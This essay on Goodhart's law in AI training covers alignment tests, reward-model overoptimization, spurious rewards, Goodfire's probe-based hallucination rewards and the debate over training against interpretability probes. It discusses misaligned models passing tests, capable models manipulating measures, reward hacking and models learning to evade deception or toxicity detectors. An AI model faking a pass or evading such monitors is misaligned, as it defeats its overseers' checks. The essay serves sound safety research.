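Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 of each kind pass a test. A developer who discards failures and tries other ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned model half the time. This takes between five and six models on average, since only 180 in 1,000 pass.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

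odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the pass rates are 90% and 10%, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1. This calculation holds for any test with these pass rates, even one that nobody understands, as long as each new model is an independent draw from the same pool.

If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and every model learns to pass, the result depends on what happens to the 810 misaligned models that would otherwise have failed. Training might change each one only slightly, into a similar misaligned model that passes. Only 100 of the 1,000 passing models, or 10%, would then be aligned. This is an assumption about training that can't be derived from the pass rates. If training made some of the 810 models aligned, the share would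 be higher, but it would have to align about half of them to match the 50% from discarding failures.

The assumption is most plausible when passing the test is much easier than being aligned. If the company with the crossword quiz announces that it will pay suppliers for high scores, rather than simply buying whichever chatbots score highest, suppliers can give their chatbots a crossword dictionary. That costs much less than making them better at customer service.

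### Why the 50% may not hold

A developer's ideas usually come from the same few people and rely on similar data and methods, so they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But a failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, which is no better than using the first model without testing it. Real candidates probably fall somewhere between this case and one where each idea succeeds or fails independently.

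Using the test repeatedly causes a related problem, because developers rarely pick their next idea at random. They look at what failed, adjust it and try again. If a developer makes 50 small variations on one misaligned model, and each has a separate 10% chance of passing, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will pass while still being misaligned. This amounts to a slow form of training on the test. With only a few attempts, it does far less damage than direct training, since each attempt reveals only a pass or a failure.

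The 50% also depends on a fairly high base rate and a good test. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Several tests would help if their errors were unrelated. In the original example, passing a second, equally good test would then raise the 50% to 90%.

Training on the test is sometimes the better choice. A developer who can train only one model has an 82% chance of seeing it fail and having no replacement. Training on the test might also push the model in a good direction, especially early on, before it is capable enough to fake a pass. Suppose this raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made every model pass. Passing would no longer be evidence of alignment, but the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from using the test only to select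 a model. The developer would need a held-out signal to find out that this had happened.

### Three reasons a signal can predict an outcome

Whether training on a signal helps depends largely on why the signal predicts the outcome. The signal may cause the outcome, result from it, or share a cause with it. Suppose the company has three measures of its chatbots, and each correlates 0.6 with the number of requests a chatbot resolves.

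| Signal | Why it predicts resolved requests | A direct way to raise it | Effect on resolved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles the chatbot can look up | The articles help it answer | Add more useful articles | They rise |
| Customers who write "thank you" | People give thanks when their problem is solved | Ask every customer to write it | None |
| Crossword quiz score | A large vocabulary helps with both | Add a crossword dictionary | None |

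All three measures are equally good for choosing between existing chatbots, because the gain from selection depends on the size of the correlation, not the reason for it. As with leadership training for managers, the company would need an experiment to find out which measure is worth raising.

How the company raises the signal also matters. If it improved quiz scores by giving its chatbots a larger vocabulary, they would resolve more requests too. But training on quiz scores rewards higher scores whether they come from a larger vocabulary or from the dictionary.

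### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. Before assigning patients at random, the researchers checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

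The extra beats still predicted death in untreated patients, but suppressing them did not lower patients' risk to that of people who never had many. Damaged heart muscle may cause both the extra beats and sudden death, in which case removing the beats leaves the damage in place. This would explain why the drugs brought no benefit, but not why more patients died. The drugs must also have done harm, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms. The trial discredited suppressing extra beats with these drugs, but doctors could still reasonably use the beats to decide which patients to watch closely.

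### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, and an early version of the idea to a 1969 article by Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod table with Fiske. The law is too strong if taken literally, since pretraining loss has remained useful through years of optimisation.

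Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish several ways optimisation goes wrong. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and some unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality only 2 points above average, because noise accounts for half the difference. Higher scores still go with better answers, so selecting for a higher score still improves quality on average, but by less than the score increases.

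Optimisation can do more damage when it produces answers unlike those in the original data, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Among the answers raters saw, longer ones may have been better, but a ten-page answer isn't necessarily better than a two-page one. Length can also mislead within the usual range. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a language model can then score higher by padding its answers. This is causal Goodhart, the same mistake as treating the crossword score as a cause of good service. Finally, a capable model might deliberately manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

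### How far developers can optimise a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured these losses in models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and checked the results against the gold scores.

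The researchers optimised for the small reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers select the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on the scores.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they used KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. If the original model gave an answer 1% of the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

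best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The score starts at 0. The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both can depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
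| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from 6, although the small reward model scores the winner much higher. Reinforcement learning produces the same rise and fall, peaking where d equals e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues developed the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

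Strong enough selection can therefore also fail. In the alignment example, the test gave only a pass or a fail and had fixed error rates, so drawing again from an independent pool could not push the chance of alignment below 50%. But keeping the highest of 22,000 scores is much more likely to select an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before quality fell, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

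The experiment used a reward model in place of people, so it left out any gap between the answers people approve of and the answers that are good for them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as its main limitation.

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are the outcome. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in the outcome is better established than its exact formula.

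Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The average gain can't exceed:

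σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The reasoning is similar to the earlier calculation for hiring the best of several applicants. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best answer rises very slowly as the number of answers grows. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than the data supports brings no further gain and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

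To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices (M). They recorded the highest gain that best-of-n sampling reached with each smaller model. For the smallest size of reward model, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these gains, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when developers train the language model itself.

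### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the answers matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model is not always the best choice for reinforcement learning, which also needs the rewards to differ noticeably among the answers the language model tends to give.

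Suppose a language model gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, and a terrible one once in a million tries. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.49 and −1 ranks all three correctly. But the good answer scores only 0.01 above the average, so each round of training makes it only slightly more probable. The variance of the rewards is about 0.0001. If the reward model scored the good answer 1 and the bad one 0, the variance would be about 0.25 and training would go much faster. Razin and colleagues show that the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum ten times longer.

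Training can also work quickly with a very inaccurate reward model. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and the reward model scores the best one far above the rest but ranks the other nine in reverse order. It ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly. Training against it will still soon make the best answer common, provided the language model already gives that answer sometimes.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the source of true scores. They compared five ordinary reward models with a sixth that ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did but gave the answers very similar scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale so that the differences didn't come from one reward model using larger numbers. The five ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own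 answers correctly, but the sixth raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

After one pass through the training data, the gain in true score correlated 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including a reward model built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. This advantage can disappear with longer training, because the true score levels off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall. Developers therefore need accuracy as well as variance if fast early progress is to continue.

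The variance in scores depends on the language model as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's usual answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models varied from one language model to another, so a developer can't choose the best reward model for training from accuracy rankings alone.

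### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception to the expectation that a reward with no information about the right answer teaches a model nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

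| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The results did not carry over to most other models. Rewards unrelated to correctness almost never helped Meta's Llama 3 models or the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. These rewards also helped Qwen less on new problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

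Shao and colleagues think that training strengthened Qwen's useful habit of including Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers included code. The researchers also made Qwen begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. These results are good evidence that the habit contributes to the gains, but not that it explains all of them. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen's MATH-500 score rose as much as before.

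It is harder to explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less so. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to clipping, a rule that limits how far training on one batch of answers can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, but for a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never stops the most likely tokens from becoming more probable, so training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

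Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that clipping favours likely tokens but argue that Qwen was recalling answers from pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

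Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined performance. Long arithmetic problems differ from contest mathematics in more than novelty, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory. But together with the completed problems, it makes memory a very plausible source of much of the gain on MATH-500.

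Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the same thing inside the model. As Qwen was trained on wrong answers, it became better at predicting the stored answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama got worse at both. The researchers traced the recall to a few middle layers, and they could raise or lower performance on the problems Qwen had seen by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Because they changed the activations instead of only reading them, this is evidence that the model uses the mechanism.

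Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their experiments on Qwen, random rewards often raised scores without clipping, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without it. With clipping, scores could fall. Chen and colleagues also report a gain from random rewards in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before the run broke down. The effect therefore isn't unique to Qwen, but memory could still explain it, because Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having seen MATH-500.

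Chen and colleagues' explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards go to the wrong answers. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, each correct answer earns 1 and the group's average is 0.75, so the correct answers have a total lead of 12 × 0.25 = 3. By their formula, random rewards reduce this lead by an average of 3, to zero. The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, since the losses also vary less when most answers are correct, but it doesn't explain why these models' scores rise.

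Some of the gain may not be an improvement in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better before training without the standard chat format, and much of the apparent gain only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has improved through training should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) also blamed flaws in evaluation and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. Shao and colleagues themselves say in their 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in ability.

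These findings suggest inexpensive checks for anyone who proposes a new reward, including one based on a model's internal state. The developer can repeat the training with random rewards, try the new reward on a model from another family, and test the trained models on questions written after pretraining. If the model trained on random rewards improves as much, the higher score is no evidence that the new reward measures anything.

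## Using readings of a model's internal state as training rewards

Language models often state invented facts confidently, a fault researchers call hallucination. Training it away takes a lot of work because someone has to check each claim before a training algorithm can reward or penalise it. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published a method that takes less work. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a fact-checker's verdicts from a model's activations, then used the probes' scores as the reward.

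### How the probes learned to grade

The model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, each worded to draw out a long answer full of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and searched the web to decide whether each one was supported. It did this twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both runs agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest stayed undecided.

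The researchers then showed Gemma each unsupported claim and prompted it to stand by the claim, retract it or correct it. Gemma proposed corrections for 48% of the claims, but Gemini accepted only 15% of these corrections. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, since the model only has to identify the part it can't support. Gemma retracted just 13% of the claims, and Gemini accepted 69% of the retractions.

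The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations, using Gemini's verdicts as labels. One probe finds where a claim begins and ends, another estimates whether the claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers.

Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model in training answers a question.
2. The first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
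3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 alternative responses.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each response, and a probe scores the copy's activations.
5. The training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable.

Retractions receive about two-thirds of the reward for equally good corrections, and maintaining a flagged claim receives none. The original Gemma also checks that each response is readable and specific.

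The copy in step 4 never changes, so its activations depend only on the text it reads. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes. The later paper *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train a model that writes practice tasks. Even with a frozen copy, some text still scores higher than it should, which is the usual problem with reward models.

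### The 58% fall and its parts

The probes keep running after training. When they flag a claim in a new answer, the model writes 32 responses, and the software inserts one with a high probe score into the answer before the model continues. On held-out questions, the full system left 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma did. The counts below are averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall, in percentage points |
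|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims these resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The largest part comes from how an inserted correction affects the rest of the answer. A model that has just withdrawn a false date is less likely to build on it, and may also become more careful in general. The answers contained about 7% fewer claims, far too small a drop to explain the improvement.

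Much of this effect needs no training. According to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections written by the original Gemma gives a reduction of 24.9 points. The untrained model with the same monitoring reaches about 31% when the claims it resolves are also counted. Using the probes as a reward therefore added about 27 points, less than half of the headline figure. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions. In a single run it reached 39.4%, and the model's unaided answers didn't improve. The model does seem to have learned something from the reward that it didn't learn from copying good examples.

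The 13 points for resolved claims are a net figure. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. A retraction can count as a success without giving the reader the correct fact. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the actual year was 2019. The model then said that it wasn't aware of such a deal in 2005 and that the reader should check the source, and Gemini accepted this retraction.

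The savings are large, but their size depends on whether the labels used to train the probes are counted. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost $3,818. The researchers estimate that Gemini's verdicts on the same responses would have cost $344,064, at 3.5 cents for each of 9.8 million searches. This comparison leaves out the verdicts Gemini had already supplied for training the probes, which would come to nearly $60,000 at the same price. Including them reduces the saving on one training run from about 90-fold to between five- and sixfold. A developer who reused the probes would pay for the labels only once. But training on Gemini's verdicts might improve the model more per response than training on the probes' predictions of them.

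### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini also graded the final result, using the same instructions and search tools it had used to label the probes' training data. Its mistakes therefore affect both the reward and the grades used to check that reward.

Suppose Gemini often marks true but obscure claims as unsupported because a web search doesn't find them. The probes would learn to flag such claims, the model would learn to avoid them, and Gemini would mark fewer claims as unsupported. A modest number of these mistakes could produce the model's unaided improvement, which is fewer than two claims per answer, but they are much less likely to explain the whole fall of ten claims.

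As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, with their own web searches, though they give no error rate when they describe this audit. They also found that the trained model makes as many claims as before when nothing is inserted, so it hadn't simply become vague. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, the judge preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, but the judge was again Gemini. Better evidence would come from people who check a sample of claims without knowing which model wrote them.

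### Whether the probes read belief or imitate the grader

Prasad and colleagues describe the probes as measuring the model's belief about a claim. On this view, Gemma has information that a statement is doubtful but doesn't use it when writing. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including that earlier training rewarded confident answers or that the model is unsure whether the user wants fact or fiction.

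One experiment supports the idea that the activations contain unused information. The original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. Choosing among them by the probes' scores resolved about 34% of the false claims that the probes had caught. Choosing by Gemma's own written ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, resolved about 22%. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, and Gemma had no such training for its ratings. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from having learned to grade from those verdicts. A fairer comparison would first train Gemma to predict the verdicts in words.

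The probe may predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's own doubt, but it may also use the type of claim, and the labels fit both explanations equally well. If Gemma usually gets citations and exact dates wrong, a probe that recognises citations and exact dates will do well even when Gemma has no doubts about them. The researchers found that the probe's scores are well calibrated (about 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 are false according to Gemini), but this would be expected under either explanation.

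As with lie detectors, researchers could tell the two explanations apart by using claims about which Gemma is confident but wrong. Even if the results supported the belief explanation, they would be evidence about the frozen copy as it reads the trained model's text. They would be little evidence of what the trained model believed when it wrote that text.

For reducing hallucinations, it doesn't matter much which explanation is right. The reward has to favour responses that a fact-checker would accept, and the researchers can check that directly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same practical view and uses probes simply as cheap judges. The probes read a frozen small model's internal state and are trained on a stronger model's grades, and their output supplies the reward. The labels for that reward cost about $2.43.

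Whether the probe reads the model's beliefs or imitates Gemini's verdicts becomes important if developers want to use it on claims that Gemini can't grade. Prasad and colleagues hope that the method will help with behaviour that is hard to supervise, including behaviour critical to alignment. A probe that reads beliefs might still work on claims that nobody can check. If the probe only imitates Gemini, its training gives little reason to trust it on those claims, because there are no reliable verdicts for it to match.

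About one in seven of the flagged claims was true. The original Gemma stood by between 29% and 44% of these true claims, depending on the run. After training, the model stood by at most about one in a thousand, because the reward rules give credit for corrections and retractions but never for standing by a claim. The 58% already counts each wrongly withdrawn claim as an error. But the change is also a reason to doubt that the trained model is more honest, since an honest model would sometimes stand by a claim it had got right.

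Repeated retractions derailed about 3% of answers. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a false detail and explained what the case involved, but later in the same answer it wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case. At least one of these statements misreports the model's knowledge, so its retractions are a poor guide to its beliefs.

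### Training against toxicity with probes and with a text classifier

Goodfire's method does not apply the rewarded probe to the model being trained, but developers may still want to know whether probes will work on the finished model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, examined this using toxic language, which is easy to check for in a model's answers. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to abusive online comments.

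The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. In one version of the experiment, an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies. In another, a probe picked them by reading the original model's activations. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. Afterwards they measured how well probes could still detect toxicity, testing both probes kept out of training and new ones fitted to the finished model.

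| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The classifier seems to have worked slightly better than the probes, but the test used 100 comments, so its lead over a single probe is three replies. The classifier also graded the results, which favours the model it helped train.

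The last two columns show that toxicity stayed easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the classifier, which is surprising because the classifier never reads activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because in both versions the model learned only from pairs of texts, and the probe's scores were used only before training began. The difference might come from the particular replies selected using the probe, or from chance, since the researchers ran each version once and call their results noisy.

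A second experiment trained the model to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty based on the probe's reading of the model as it changed. The penalty reduced toxicity only slightly, as it rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it. Detection also worsened only slightly. The penalised probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe without the penalty, and a new probe reached 0.973.

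Toxicity remained detectable whenever a probe supplied the training signal. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model stopped processing things in a toxic way or only stopped writing toxic replies. They also tested only one small model, and toxicity is visible in the output, so their result is weak evidence about deception.

### The case for keeping internal readings out of training

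Goodfire wants to use internal readings for much more than reducing hallucinations. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes a future in which developers use these readings throughout training to choose what a model learns from each example. If a text explains arithmetic in the style of a pirate, they could let the model learn the arithmetic but not the style.

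Many people who work on AI safety objected. *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a public discussion of the plan, calls it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's name for training an AI with tools for reading its internal state. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work as part of the reward.

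The critics want developers to keep internal readings out of training and use them to evaluate the finished model. They argue that developers need some evidence that training hasn't shaped, that internal readings are the best source of it, and that using these readings in training would make them unreliable as evidence.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept proxies based on a model's answers, so he sees no principled reason to forbid proxies based on its activations. Developers might even be able to use internal readings to specify goals that are hard to specify otherwise, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching.

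A commenter answered that the objection was specifically to training on activations. Developers who train on a model's answers can still examine its written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and the worrying readings disappear, they have nothing left to examine. I think the commenter is right. Nanda's comparison shows that a probe can be as legitimate a reward as anything else, but when developers use their last independent check as a reward, a good result on that check becomes weaker evidence.

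However, leaving probes out of the reward may not keep them independent. In Wehner and Fritz's first experiment, detection was worst after training that never used a probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that existing training methods also threaten developers' ability to monitor models, and argues for a more nuanced view than a ban. A developer who wants to rely on a held-out probe would still need to retest it on the finished model.

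### Whether training on one probe spoils the others

Nanda also argues that internal readings need not all fail together. Simple probes might fail while more complex ones still work, or probes for one concept might fail while probes for others work. McGrath similarly proposes using one set of tools in training and another for the final check. Training uses its tools constantly, so they need to be fast. The final check happens only once, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

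McGrath says that the tension between the two uses is real, and that his solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a leading model. He also admits that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets of tools can be. Campbell and Fiske had the same worry about tests that share a method. For example, Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes differed from the training probes only in which examples they had learned from, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different kind of tool would also have worked.

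Nanda also distinguishes a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the model changes, from one that developers refit every hundred steps or so. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works. Repeated refitting worries him more, because it puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. He concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

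Early evidence supports Nanda about frozen probes but goes against him about refitting. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against frozen probes could reach zero training loss and still comply with harmful requests, though new probes could still detect harmfulness. Training against continually refitted probes made models less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties. But Nanda's worry was about what happens eventually, so longer or stronger training might still support him.

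Goodfire freezes both the probe and the model that the probe reads. It reports that the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. The monitoring probes caught about 62% of the original Gemma's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. Goodfire sees the reward probe result as an encouraging sign that developers can train on some internal readings and still use them afterward.

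The sign would be stronger evidence if training had changed the model more. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes several other models whose activations were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning. Probes carried over, but the paper excludes those models because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe survives change. Goodfire's model may be a similar case, since its next-token probabilities diverge from the original model's by less than 0.02 per token on average. The result is still useful to someone planning equally light training, but it doesn't show what much heavier training would do.

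### Whether probes are worth saving for the final check

Nanda doubts that developers would be giving up much. He wrote in February 2026 that he trusted no lie detectors, and that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention internal readings in the documents it publishes with new models. He considered these uses experimental and thought no important decision depended on them. The later stress tests are good evidence for his view, since most detectors tracked obedience to instructions rather than truth.

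His doubt also weakens the case for using the same probes in training. If a deception probe isn't reliable enough to audit a model, rewarding its readings may teach the model something other than honesty. A probe that is unreliable now may also improve, and developers will then want models on which it still works.

Part of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. One of Nanda's critics expects companies to adopt any method that seems to stop reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task, unless someone has already shown that it damages their detectors. The critic thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily demonstrate such damage and that he would probably give the job to a junior researcher. He also thought companies were unlikely to use internal readings in training their leading models soon, because it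 would complicate delicate systems. Another commenter estimated that the work would take a few days.

Nanda's defense of research is stronger. An experiment on a small model does not affect the probes for other models, and such experiments are needed to settle the argument about frozen and refitted probes. The critics' best reply is that successful research makes commercial use more likely.

Steven Byrnes shares many of the critics' fears but offers a limited defence of the general idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). His example in the discussion of Goodfire is human compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain apparently attaches reward to the content of a belief. Compassion also doesn't usually wear off with age. Byrnes thinks that some AI designs could have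 a reward like this, but that finding them will take a theory that nobody has yet. The example shows that a stable arrangement is possible, but it doesn't give developers much help in building one, because evolution had a very long time to arrive at compassion.

The risk to a developer also depends on what the probe is for. Nanda guesses that using internal readings to make a model write tidier code would do little harm, and that using them against behaviour auditors later need to detect would do more. Training on a hallucination probe is among the safer cases, because the developer can still pay people to check a few hundred of the model's claims against outside sources. After training on a deception probe, a developer may have no way other than the probe to find out whether the deception has stopped.

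## Arguments over whether a signal must be understood before it is used

A developer who rewards a deception probe and then relies on its readings is trusting it in conditions where nobody has checked it. That may be reckless if nobody knows what the probe measures either. The best argument for requiring a known meaning runs as follows:

1. Evidence that a signal predicts an outcome covers only the conditions in which someone has checked.
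2. Developers train AI systems, and people use them, in other conditions.
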